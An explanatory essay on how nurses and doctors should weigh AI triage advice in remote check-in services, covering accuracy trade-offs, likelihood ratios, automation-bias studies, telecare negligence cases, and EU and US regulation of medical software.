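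The best argument for clinicians relying on their own judgement is that they have information the software lacks. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) point out in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that what patients say about their illness may not fit the categories a system can process. Clinicians can also explain decisions they make themselves, whereas a nurse who delays a visit only because the software advised it may have no reason to give if the patient asks why.

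Although clinicians have the right to decide, in the experiments described earlier they often accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar's team. An AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists on one measure and 90% on another. Seeing the model's results did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave those results too little weight.

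### Defer to whichever is more accurate

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors come close to this rule in a JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task such as diagnosis, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably worsen the results.

An invented example shows the logic. Suppose the choice is whether to ring someone. The software is right in 90% of cases and the nurse in 75%, and they make their mistakes independently. They disagree in 30% of cases:

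- Software right, nurse wrong: 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5%
- Nurse right, software wrong: 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%

The software is right in three out of four disagreements. If the nurse overrules it in a random half of them, accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%, but if she overrules it only when she is right, accuracy rises to 97.5%. So whether clinicians should defer to the software depends on whether they can tell which disagreements they are right about.

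The evidence on combining clinicians' judgement with AI is mostly discouraging. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people were better than AI, but where AI was better, the combination did worse than AI alone. Similarly, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of kidney cases without an LLM's help and 57.5% with it, compared with 77.1% for the LLM alone.

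Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, though. In a written case, the clinician usually has no information that the software lacks, so these results are weak evidence about cases where a nurse has heard a patient struggling for breath. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the essay, Ranji adds that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't necessarily mean better outcomes for patients. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, also have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

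### Either can escalate, but both must stand down

Under this rule, a problem goes unnoticed only if the nurse and the software both miss it. Suppose the software has Sentinel's error rates, while the nurse notices 70% of problems and wrongly worries about 10% of people without one. If their errors are independent:

- Problems missed: 0.115 × 0.30 ≈ 3.5%
- People without a problem whom staff follow up: 1 − (0.857 × 0.90) ≈ 23%

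In the service described earlier, which checks on 1,000 people a day, five of whom have a problem, staff would find about 4.8 problems instead of the software's 4.4. They would also follow up 228 people unnecessarily instead of 143, which works out to roughly 210 extra calls for each extra problem found. If the nurse and the software tend to miss the same people, staff would find fewer extra problems.

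The rule also requires someone to look at every check-in, including the 853 or so that the software leaves unflagged. Reviewing the unflagged ones would take 6.6 hours a day at 28 seconds each, the upper end of what clinicians typically spent in the Sentinel study. The nurse could save time by reviewing, among the unflagged people, only those whose problems the software is most likely to miss, such as those who gave one-word answers.

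### How the rules handle hard cases

| Case | Clinician decides | Defer to the more accurate | Either can escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse hears breathlessness, software advises review within 14 days | Nurse acts | Nurse waits, if accuracy means average accuracy | Nurse acts |
| Software rates a rapid weight gain urgent, clinician sees no issue | Nobody rings | Someone rings | Someone rings |
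| Software recommends blood thinners, equally accurate doctor prefers monitoring | Patient is monitored | No answer | No answer |

The case of the breathless woman counts against deferring to the software only if the rule for deferring is based on average accuracy. The software's record comes from readings it assessed without hearing the patient, and the Sentinel study did not compare it with clinicians who had just spoken to the patient. A sensible rule would therefore let the nurse act. But the exception has to be narrow, because a nurse nearly always has some information that the software lacks. Breathlessness in someone with heart failure is a strong warning sign, whereas a feeling that the woman "sounds like herself" is much weaker evidence and would be a poor reason to dismiss a flag.

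The second case is like that of the 87-year-old in the Sentinel study, whose weight gain worried the two doctors who reviewed it but not most of the original raters. If the clinician always decides, a patient like her will not get a call.

Pozzi and colleagues invented the third case to show how rules fail. A 75-year-old arrives at hospital suddenly short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in the lung. The patient has a history of bleeding in the gut and worries about taking blood thinners again. The software, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose, while the doctor prefers close monitoring. Neither choice is simply the cautious one, because blood thinners can cause serious bleeding and an untreated clot can be fatal.

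Pozzi and colleagues discuss one proposal, which is to ask another physician whenever the clinician and the AI disagree. They accept that this is sometimes right but object to assuming that exactly one side is correct in every disagreement, since both may be wrong or partly right. Here it would help to find out why the recommendations differ. If the software gave too little weight to the risk of bleeding, a shorter course of blood thinners might be worth discussing.

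The next step after a check-in is usually a phone call, which takes little time and rarely does harm. This is a reason to let either the nurse or the software trigger one. The same rule would be dangerous for treatment, because a flag can be reason enough to phone a patient but not to double her dose of diuretics.

### Updating a suspicion with likelihood ratios

These rules treat each opinion as a yes or a no, but a nurse can be slightly worried or very worried. A likelihood ratio shows how much the software's result should change her suspicion. It compares how often a result occurs in people with a problem and in people without one. With Sentinel's rates:

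- Flag: sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.885 ÷ 0.143 ≈ 6.2
- No flag: (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.115 ÷ 0.857 ≈ 0.13

The ratio multiplies odds, not percentages. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. For a nurse who suspects a problem with 5% probability, the calculation after a flag is:

1. Convert the suspicion to odds: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio: 0.053 × 6.2 ≈ 0.33
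3. Convert back to a probability: 0.33 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 25%

| Nurse's suspicion beforehand | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 73% | 5% |
| 60% | 90% | 17% |

When the software raises no flag, the right decision can still depend on how worried the nurse already was. If she had little reason to worry and put the chance of a problem at 5%, the lack of a flag lowers it to 0.7%. She would have to ring about 140 such people to find one problem, which is almost 12 hours' work at five minutes a call. If a worrying call had raised her estimate to 30%, the lack of a flag lowers it only to about 5%. She would then find a problem in about one of every 18 such people, or once in an hour and a half of calls.

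Whether to ring back depends on how bad each mistake would be. At a 5% chance of a problem, the odds are 1 to 19, so ringing back makes sense if missing a problem would be more than 19 times as bad as making an unnecessary call. Leaving someone with worsening heart failure until next week easily meets that test. The test would be harder to meet if the only possible response were to send an ambulance.

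### When the calculation does not apply

The calculation works only if the nurse's suspicion and the software's flag are based on different data. Suppose she starts at 5%, sees the weight gain and raises her estimate to 30%. The software then flags the woman because of the same weight gain. Applying the calculation to that 30% would give 73%, but the flag may have added no new information, in which case 30% is still the right figure.

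The absence of a flag causes a similar problem. Kim and colleagues' results give a ratio of 0.13 across all kinds of readings, but if the nurse already knows that the person gained 2.8 kg in a week, she needs the ratio for people with similar gains.

Breathlessness heard on the phone is better evidence to combine with the software's rating, because it isn't in the data. It still isn't completely independent of the rating, since a breathless patient may also have a low blood oxygen reading. The nurse also needs to check whether the software used notes from an earlier call, as Sentinel often did in the study by Kim and colleagues. If those notes already recorded that the woman was breathless, the nurse should not count it as new information.

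A trial of dementia detection suggests that a separate source of information can help. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reports that software searching health records did not increase new diagnoses by itself (10.3%, compared with 12.4% without it). When clinics combined it with a questionnaire about the patient, the rate rose to 15.4%. The questionnaire may explain most of that increase, so the trial is weak evidence for combining the two but a good reason to ask the patient.

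The other condition is that the software's accuracy holds for patients like this one. In the earlier example of someone who says very little, a check-in caught only 30% of problems. If its specificity were the same as Sentinel's, the ratio for no flag would be 0.70 ÷ 0.857 ≈ 0.82. A nurse's 30% suspicion of a problem would then fall only to 26%, so the nurse should act almost as if the software had not assessed the person.

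The ratio is uncertain even for Sentinel's own patients because it depends on only 12 missed readings. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.23, which would lower a 30% suspicion to between 3% and 9%. These percentages are the chance that most clinicians would consider the reading actionable, not that the patient will be admitted to hospital.

### Questions to ask of a suggestion

Few nurses will multiply odds between phone calls, but they can cover much of the same ground with four questions:

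1. What information did the software use? A rating that took account of the woman's diagnosis, weight and last call deserves more weight than one based on her blood pressure alone. If today's weight never arrived, the absence of a flag says nothing about it.
2. What do I know that wasn't in its data? The nurse has heard the woman pause for breath. She should record this and can have the software rate the case again, but she shouldn't wait for a new rating before acting.
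3. What would each mistake cost? An unnecessary call costs a few minutes and perhaps some worry. A missed problem could cost the woman the chance of early treatment.
4. Can I check quickly? The nurse can ask whether the woman is more breathless lying down and whether her ankles are swollen. She can also ask her to step on the scales again.

The nurse should compare the software's explanation with the original reading or with what the patient says, because reading the explanation alone doesn't count as a check. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

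If the system's suggestion conflicts with the clinician's own judgement, the clinician should usually decide by comparing the harm each mistake could do. For example, a nurse who is unsure whether she heard breathlessness could settle it with a second call, which would take little time.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to protect a clinician's judgement is to have them record it before they see the software's suggestion. Yan (2026) tested this approach with trainee teachers in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigning 160 trainees in China to judge classroom situations either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading.

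Participants who judged first had 91% higher odds of choosing the experts' preferred plan and reasoning when the advice was misleading (95% confidence interval 41% to 159% higher). When the advice was right, their odds were 18% lower (interval 40% lower to 13% higher). The decrease could be due to chance, but it's also possible that judging first did lower their odds.

Suppose that people who see the advice first choose correctly half the time. By those odds, judging first would raise their accuracy to 66% when the advice is misleading and lower it to 45% when the advice is right. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the advice were wrong. Judging first mainly protects against bad advice. Nurses may also respond to advice differently from trainee teachers.

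A trial with doctors seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases each and a customised version of GPT-4. They randomly assigned participants, by session, either to see the AI's assessment before giving their own or to answer first and then revise. In both groups, the AI could also list where its assessment and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and criticise each.

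| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 in favour of the AI going first). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9% higher (P = .026). The 75% baseline comes from the initial answers of those who judged first, so some of their improvement may come from taking a second look at the case.

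These results are compatible with Yan's because the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial usually gave good advice, so physicians could be expected to do better when it had more influence. The trial did not include planted errors to test whether physicians would resist them. The advice also did some harm. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's assessment, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it but fell in 12.

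The trial also revealed a problem with giving the software the clinician's answer. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI was not given any answers, its lists included all three diagnoses from physicians working on the same cases only 3% of the time.

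If software has already been given a physician's opinion, its agreement can make the physician more confident without adding any evidence. In a check-in service, the software should therefore produce its own rating before it receives the nurse's opinion. The nurse can then read the software's findings and enter their own.

Judging a case before seeing the suggestion need not take much longer. Physicians who did so averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the suggestion first, a difference that could be due to chance. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an earlier experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, also found that the two orders took similar amounts of time. But a nurse who normally spends 20 seconds on a check-in would notice even a short extra step. A service could show flags immediately and hide only reassuring ratings, which are more dangerous when wrong, until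 the nurse has recorded her own view.

### Withholding or qualifying advice

Software can also withhold advice that is likely to do more harm than good. In Rajpurkar's research, AI helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed that AI handle the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite another study in which selectively withholding recommendations reduced automation bias.

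Both approaches need a reliable measure of confidence. Software that assigns high confidence to wrong ratings of people who say "fine" would keep the cases it should hand over. Withholding a rating because the software is uncertain can also cause false reassurance, so the nurse's screen should show "not assessed" and someone should look at the case.

A system can also give its advice along with the conditions that would change it. Wang and colleagues designed their lung cancer system to do this. For a frail patient whose cancer might have returned, it ranked a cautious form of radiotherapy first, with palliative or supportive care as the fallback. It also listed the tests that would decide between them, including an assessment of whether the patient's lungs could tolerate treatment.

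Physicians using the system scored 5.2 points higher than those who could only search the same medical references. The study does not show how much of that gain came from stating conditions, or whether conditions help people reject wrong advice. Conditions would still be useful in a check-in. If the recommendation had been "review within 14 days, but ring today if she is breathless", the nurse would have known at once that the 14-day timescale no longer applied.

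### What real oversight needs

None of these measures helps if the person checking the software can't do the job properly. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that says this person must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that human oversight often reassures more than it protects, partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from examining the output properly.

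A check-in service could easily fail to meet each condition. A nurse may not know that the software never receives the sound of the call, or may have 20 seconds for a case that needs ten minutes. She may need a manager's permission to change an urgency rating. And if she rings at 6 p.m. on a Friday and hears that the woman is breathless, overruling the software achieves little unless a doctor can see the woman that evening.

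*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that organisations specify who reviews a recommendation and when, what information they have, whether they can reverse it and how they record the review. This would make some failures easy to spot, such as a schedule that gives one nurse 400 ratings to approve in an hour, or nine seconds for each.

A clinician may also accept a suggestion because disagreeing takes more work. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be harmless, though an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, justify not taking a biopsy and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the tool was right. Accepting the flag is easier but could lead to an unnecessary procedure.

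If a check-in service makes a nurse write a paragraph to raise an urgency rating but lets her accept a low one with a single click, it discourages the calls that would catch the software's most dangerous mistakes. She should be able to raise a rating with one click and add her reasons after ringing the patient.

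## Who is responsible when a recommendation is wrong or missed

Suppose nobody rings the woman with heart failure on the second Monday, and on Wednesday an ambulance takes her to hospital, struggling for breath. Her daughter asks who is responsible. She could mean any of four things:

- Who caused the harm?
- Who had a duty to prevent it?
- Who owes the family an explanation?
- Who owes her mother compensation?

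The answers may point to different people. If the woman's sister kept her on a long call when a check-in was due, the sister helped cause the missed check-in but had no duty to keep the line free. A council that runs the service owes the family an account of what happened, even if all its staff acted properly. A manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless.

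The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Southampton City Council (24 001 037)* (2024) separates the four. A woman pressed her alarm at 11.11 p.m. and told the council's adviser that she could not breathe. The adviser called an ambulance within minutes and followed up through the night, but it took almost eight hours to arrive, and by then she had died. The council did not cause the delay, but it had a duty to ask whether she wanted her daughter told, or to send a responder to wait with her. Its adviser did neither, so she died alone.

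The daughter mainly wanted to find out what had happened that night. The council had apologised but refused to say more, because its investigation of the adviser was confidential. The Ombudsman gave her a timeline of the calls and recommended a further apology and £300, which it called a symbolic amount.

When a coroner in England or Wales reports a risk of further deaths to an organisation, the organisation must reply within 56 days. The report creates no other civil or criminal obligation, as Godfrey noted in the case of the man with Huntington's disease.

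Some families who complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman get no explanation from it. In *Tendring District Council (19 002 673)*, a woman complained that the council had not followed procedure when her grandmother did not respond to a telecare call. The Ombudsman could not investigate because the service was part of the council's social housing. In *East Sussex County Council (22 005 836)* (2022), a man said his mother's alarm call had gone unanswered for 45 minutes. The Ombudsman closed the case because its investigation was unlikely to add to the council's.

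An explanation also depends on records. In the Housing Ombudsman's *Housing 21 (202220722)* (2023), neighbours heard a man in a retirement flat calling for help at about 2 p.m. He had fallen and had a stroke, and he said he had been on the floor since 2.30 a.m. The landlord's log showed that the manager had rung at 9.30 a.m. and the man had said he was well. His family did not believe this, but the landlord did not make audio recordings of its welfare calls, so the Ombudsman could not establish any failure. Recordings of automated calls could make such disputes easier to settle, if the service keeps them.

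### When offering to monitor creates a duty

To win a negligence claim, a person generally has to show that someone owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. English and American law seldom require a stranger to rescue anyone, but someone who offers to protect a person can acquire a duty by doing so.

In *Brown v. MedScope America Corporation et al* (2023), the US District Court for the Middle District of Georgia applied a widely used statement of this rule. Anyone who takes on a service necessary for someone's safety, whether or not they charge for it, must perform it with reasonable care. They may be liable if their carelessness increases the risk of harm, or if harm results because someone relied on them.

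Loretta Lewis, who had a chronic lung disease, pressed her MedScope pendant at 11.42 one morning in 2019 because she could not breathe. An operator at AvantGuard, the company MedScope used to answer its calls, asked the local 911 service for an ambulance. When the operator switched back to Lewis at 11.45, she could no longer hear her. The operator did not contact 911 again for about 15 minutes, and had not asked whether the paramedics could get in.

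The ambulance arrived at 11.50, but the doors were locked, so the paramedics had to wait for a fire crew and didn't reach Lewis for at least 18 minutes. She went into cardiac arrest and died three days later. A 911 supervisor testified that if the operator had reported losing contact, the dispatcher would have sent a fire engine immediately. The fire crew took just over three minutes to arrive once dispatched, so it could probably have been there when the ambulance arrived.

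The companies argued that they owed Lewis nothing beyond the contract. The judge disagreed and let the case go to trial, ruling only that a jury could reasonably find them liable. MedScope's advertising was important to the decision. Lewis and her son had chosen the company after reading on its website that operators would send help and notify her contacts if they could not communicate with her. A jury could conclude that she pressed the pendant instead of dialling 911 because she believed this.

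The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result under Michigan law in *Spengler v. ADT Security* (2007). A woman who could not speak because of throat cancer pressed an emergency button supplied by ADT. The company gave the ambulance dispatcher the wrong address, which delayed help by about 16 minutes, and she died. The court held that ADT's duty to send help came only from its contract, so her son could not sue for negligence. He received the $500 that the contract allowed. He also argued false advertising, but raised it too late for the court to consider.

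American law on this point is therefore unsettled. Judges on the same appeal court disagreed again in 2014, in a case about a jewellery store's alarm, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Panel majority and dissent lock horns over duty of care*.

If courts follow the reasoning in Brown, a free daily call can create a duty, though public bodies such as police departments often have legal protections that companies lack. The duty would cover only what the service offered to do. Maryland's warning that its calls will not lead to a 911 call makes it harder to argue that anyone relied on the state to call 911. A vendor that advertises daily monitoring but has staff only on weekdays is in a weaker position. The daughter of the woman with heart failure could argue that she stopped ringing her mother at weekends because of the advertisement.

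### What counts as reasonable care

A service with a duty of care has to act as carefully as a reasonable organisation would in the same position, so it is not liable for every mistake. Following a protocol helps to show that it took this care, but the protocol itself may be inadequate.

The death of the man with Huntington's disease raised this problem. Godfrey found that the operator had followed both his employer's protocol and the guidelines of the TEC Services Association, the British telecare industry's trade body. In its *Response from The Telecare Services Association* (2025), the association put more of the blame on the operator, citing his lack of questioning and lack of knowledge of the disease.

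That is hard to reconcile with the association's own account of the call. The protocol required operators to ask one open question and one closed question. The operator asked one open question and two closed ones, and the man's replies to the closed questions indicated that he needed no help. The employer also held the association's quality certificate, which requires an annual audit. If the operator followed the instructions of his employer and the industry, the fault lay mainly with those instructions.

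The company has since told its operators to ask two open questions and not to close a call until they have fully confirmed the person's welfare. The new rule will help only if the company defines what counts as confirmation, because the man had indicated that he was OK. The association is reviewing its own standard, but providers do not have to adopt it. The *Technology Enabled Care Policy Position Statement* from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) describes the sector as highly fragmented and partly unregulated.

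A reasonable response also depends on what a service knows about each person. A missed call is much more alarming from a woman who nearly always answers than from a neighbour who often misses calls. Waiting until the next day to follow up might be reasonable for the neighbour but careless for the woman. A service that holds both women's records would find it hard to defend treating them alike.

### Proving that care would have made a difference

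A family can prove that a service was careless and still lose, because in most negligence cases the claimant has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose a service carelessly ignores flags for 300 people who then go into hospital with heart failure, and a prompt call would have prevented a third of those admissions. Each person's chance of avoiding hospital with a prompt call was about 33%, so none of them could prove their case, even though the service caused 100 admissions.

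If a prompt call would have prevented two-thirds of the admissions, all 300 people could win their claims, including the 100 who would have been admitted anyway. Some American states soften this rule by compensating people for a lost chance of recovery. Where the rule applies in full, a check-in service could fail many people and never have to pay compensation, so a lack of successful claims is poor evidence that a service meets its duties.

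### What a contract can exclude

Monitoring companies often use their contracts to try to limit what they owe. Lifeline's *Subscriber Terms and Conditions* commit the company only to "commercially reasonable efforts" at monitoring. Personal Alarms' *Terms & Conditions* contain a release from liability for monitoring errors and cap the company's total liability at $250 or six months' fees, whichever is greater.

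Whether a court will enforce such terms depends on where the customer lives and how careless the company was. In Georgia, a business can generally use a contract to limit its liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence. The judge in Brown refused to apply the $250 cap on damages in MedScope's contract, partly because a jury could find the companies' conduct grossly negligent. MedScope had also labelled the sum an agreed estimate of damages, but it was not a reasonable estimate of the loss from a failure like this.

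New York State courts define gross negligence narrowly, as conduct that shows reckless disregard for other people's rights. Misreading one ambiguous reply would probably not qualify, but continuing to send alerts to an inbox that the provider knows nobody reads at weekends might.

Contracts can also set a deadline for suing. In *Frost v. ADT* (US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, 2020), a woman died in a fire after ADT received several alerts, failed to reach her or her backup contact, and cleared the alerts without calling the emergency services. Her family argued that ADT had promised on its website to make that call. The district court dismissed the claims, holding that the contract gave the family only one year to sue.

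A company without any such contract is more exposed to liability. In 2017, the trade magazine SDM described a lawsuit over a fall that a medical alert system had not detected. The case was heading for trial, and the magazine advised its readers to have customers sign a contract that limits liability. British law is stricter and does not let a business use a contract to escape liability for death or injury that its negligence causes.

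Agreements between companies work differently. A vendor might promise to reimburse a council for any damages the council has to pay. Barclay Damon's *Indemnification Provision in Alarm Monitoring Contract Valid Despite Unresolved Questions of Fact* (2018) explains that this kind of promise changes who pays but not what the injured person can recover.

### Five ways to fail the same woman

Suppose a council buys the check-in service from a vendor. A call centre is the responder, and it passes medical concerns to a nurse. The table lists what each party could reasonably owe the woman with heart failure, though a court might not enforce all of these duties.

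| What went wrong | Vendor | Council | Call centre | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acted on a flag | Repeat a flag that nobody opens | Fund enough staff and audit their responses | Act in time or escalate | Act once the case arrives |
| She mentioned a problem, but the software did not flag it | Test for missed problems and disclose the results | Have staff check a sample of unflagged calls | Act on anything it hears | Act on anything she hears |
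| The system gave her wrong advice | Restrict what the system can advise | Decide whether it should give advice at all | Correct advice it knows is wrong | Correct advice she knows is wrong |
| The nurse followed a wrong rating | Show what data the rating used | Give the nurse time to check | Pass on what the woman said | Compare the rating with what she knows |
| The nurse overrode a right rating | Show the reasons and error rates | Review overrides | Pass on what the woman said | Have a good reason and record it |

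When nobody acts on a flag, most of the responsibility falls on the call centre and the council, since the software may have worked perfectly. The council keeps its share of the responsibility even if it hires someone else to do the work. Mutch (2023), in *Sylvia Pollitt*, describes the death of an elderly tenant from complications of hypothermia after she reported a problem with her boiler. Her landlord passed the job to a subcontractor, which closed the case when it could not reach her. Under their agreement, the subcontractor should have referred the job back so that the landlord could check on her.

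The landlord did not know about the failed contact until after her death. Its own failure was that it did not check what happened to referrals. It had no system for tracking their outcomes, so it could not tell whether the subcontractor often closed cases this way. CASCAIDr's *Leicestershire County Council found at fault for failures in home care* (2026) reports that an English ombudsman took a similar view of home care, and concludes that councils remain responsible for failures in the care they commission. In Brown, MedScope argued that AvantGuard was an independent contractor. The judge declined to dismiss the claim on that ground because MedScope had itself promised Lewis that it would make reasonable efforts to notify the emergency services.

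A person's family may also raise the alarm. Diss Mercury's *Kenneth Mullins found dead following welfare check request* reports that friends and family of a man in sheltered housing raised concerns five times before the housing team checked on him and found him dead. Whether the team should have gone sooner does not depend on whether an earlier visit would have saved him. A service should treat a relative's concern as a flag, and a second concern as a reason to escalate.

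If the software never flags the problem, the call centre and the nurse may have had no chance to act. Suppose the woman says "fine, just tired" and the software records that she is well. Software often misjudges short answers, so the vendor cannot easily call this error unforeseeable. The council should also consider whether the person answering can reliably describe their own condition. Lee (2025), in *Derrick Tully*, criticised services for relying too much on what a man with dementia told them about himself. After a fall, he developed severe bruising on his face, but a carer wrote "No concerns" in his record. If an automated call had replaced the carer's visit, the vendor might have had no way of detecting the bruises, and the council would have made the decision to rely on calls.

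Wrong advice given directly to the woman is the hardest of the five to intercept. If the system tells her to skip her diuretic, she may do it before staff read the transcript. Her choice to follow the advice is a poor reason to blame her, since the council gave her the system and she had no practical way to check it. The vendor should have stopped the system from advising on medicines, and the council should have tested whether it still gave such advice.

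When the nurse follows a wrong rating, her share of the responsibility depends on what she could have noticed. If she heard the woman gasping for breath, her share is large. If she had only a green light on a screen and 20 seconds to approve it, the council bears more of the responsibility because it designed her job that way.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrides AI

The last case in the table, in which the nurse overrides a correct rating, may be the riskiest for a clinician in court. In 2025, researchers gave 1,334 American adults written accounts of lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung abnormality. They randomly assigned participants to five groups, one of which read nothing about AI while the other four read versions in which the radiologist had used it (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*,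 2025).

AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* reports that 72.9% of participants judged the radiologist liable when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were harsher on radiologists in this situation, but less so if they learned the AI's error rates. That makes sense, since disagreeing with software that raises many false alarms is part of a radiologist's job and looks less careless than disagreeing with software that is nearly always right.

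Error rates would matter even more for check-ins. In the earlier example, only about 3% of a service's flags were correct. A nurse who wrongly dismissed the woman's flag could cite that figure in her defence if she had first rung the woman and asked about her breathing and her ankles. She should not be able to cite it if she dismissed the flag without looking at it, because a five-minute call might have found the problem.

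A second experiment tested whether people blame doctors less for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said he had failed in his duty to the patient when he looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he looked both before and after.

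With roughly 140 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes the difference as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist, but 75% is about 40% more than 53%.

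In both cases, the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Participants were judging how careful the radiologist was as well as the result, as negligence law requires. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case, any of which could change the verdict. Participants who know that the patient was harmed may also find the mistake more obvious than it was at the time.

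If clinicians expect to be blamed mainly for overriding AI, they have a reason to accept every flag. Doing so would lead to more unnecessary calls in a check-in service and could lead to unnecessary drugs in treatment. Neither experiment asked participants to divide the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor, so the results don't show how a jury would treat a nurse whose employer gave her too little time.

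### Compensation for defective software

A person who cannot prove carelessness may still have a product liability claim, because a manufacturer has to compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their national laws to comply, and claimants will be able to recover compensation for psychological harm as well as other damage (Covington, 2025).

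The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them within the new ones. Vendors of AI check-ins change their software often, so a service that a council bought in June 2026 could come under the new rules if the vendor replaces the model in 2027.

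EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the directive's explanation that software is a product however the vendor supplies it, including when it runs on the vendor's own servers, and that AI developers count as manufacturers. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, so a vendor might argue that wrong advice like "skip your diuretic today" is only information. The better view seems to be that the fault lies in how the software works, because the system produced the advice for this particular woman, but courts have yet to settle the point.

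A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. No one can expect a check-in to catch everything, so a missed problem does not by itself make the software defective. The woman's family would have a stronger case if the vendor had sold its software for frail people living alone without testing it on people who give one-word answers.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive. But the claimant can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, according to Reed Smith. This gives vendors a strong reason to keep recordings. In Brown, AvantGuard lost the recording of Lewis's call, and her son had to build his case from other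 evidence.

Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract, as Reed Smith also notes. But they can agree with other companies on how to share the cost, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* advises them to review their contracts with suppliers and distributors. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against its EU representative or importer instead.

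The directive would give the woman little help if the software raised a correct flag and nobody read it, because the product would not be defective. The council would not usually count as a manufacturer either, but a company would if it substantially modified the software outside the vendor's control and then marketed the result. A telecare firm that replaced the vendor's emergency rules with its own before selling the service to councils might therefore count as one.

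### Medical device or decision support

Regulation works before anyone is harmed, by setting conditions that software has to meet. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

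1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from devices that take measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyses home readings can fail the first criterion. The FDA defines a pattern as repeated measurements, such as those from a continuous glucose monitor, and generally does not count occasional readings at clinic visits. A week of daily weights from connected scales looks more like a pattern, so software that analysed the woman's weight gain would probably be a device. The same software probably would not be a device if it used only a nurse's summary of one clinic visit.

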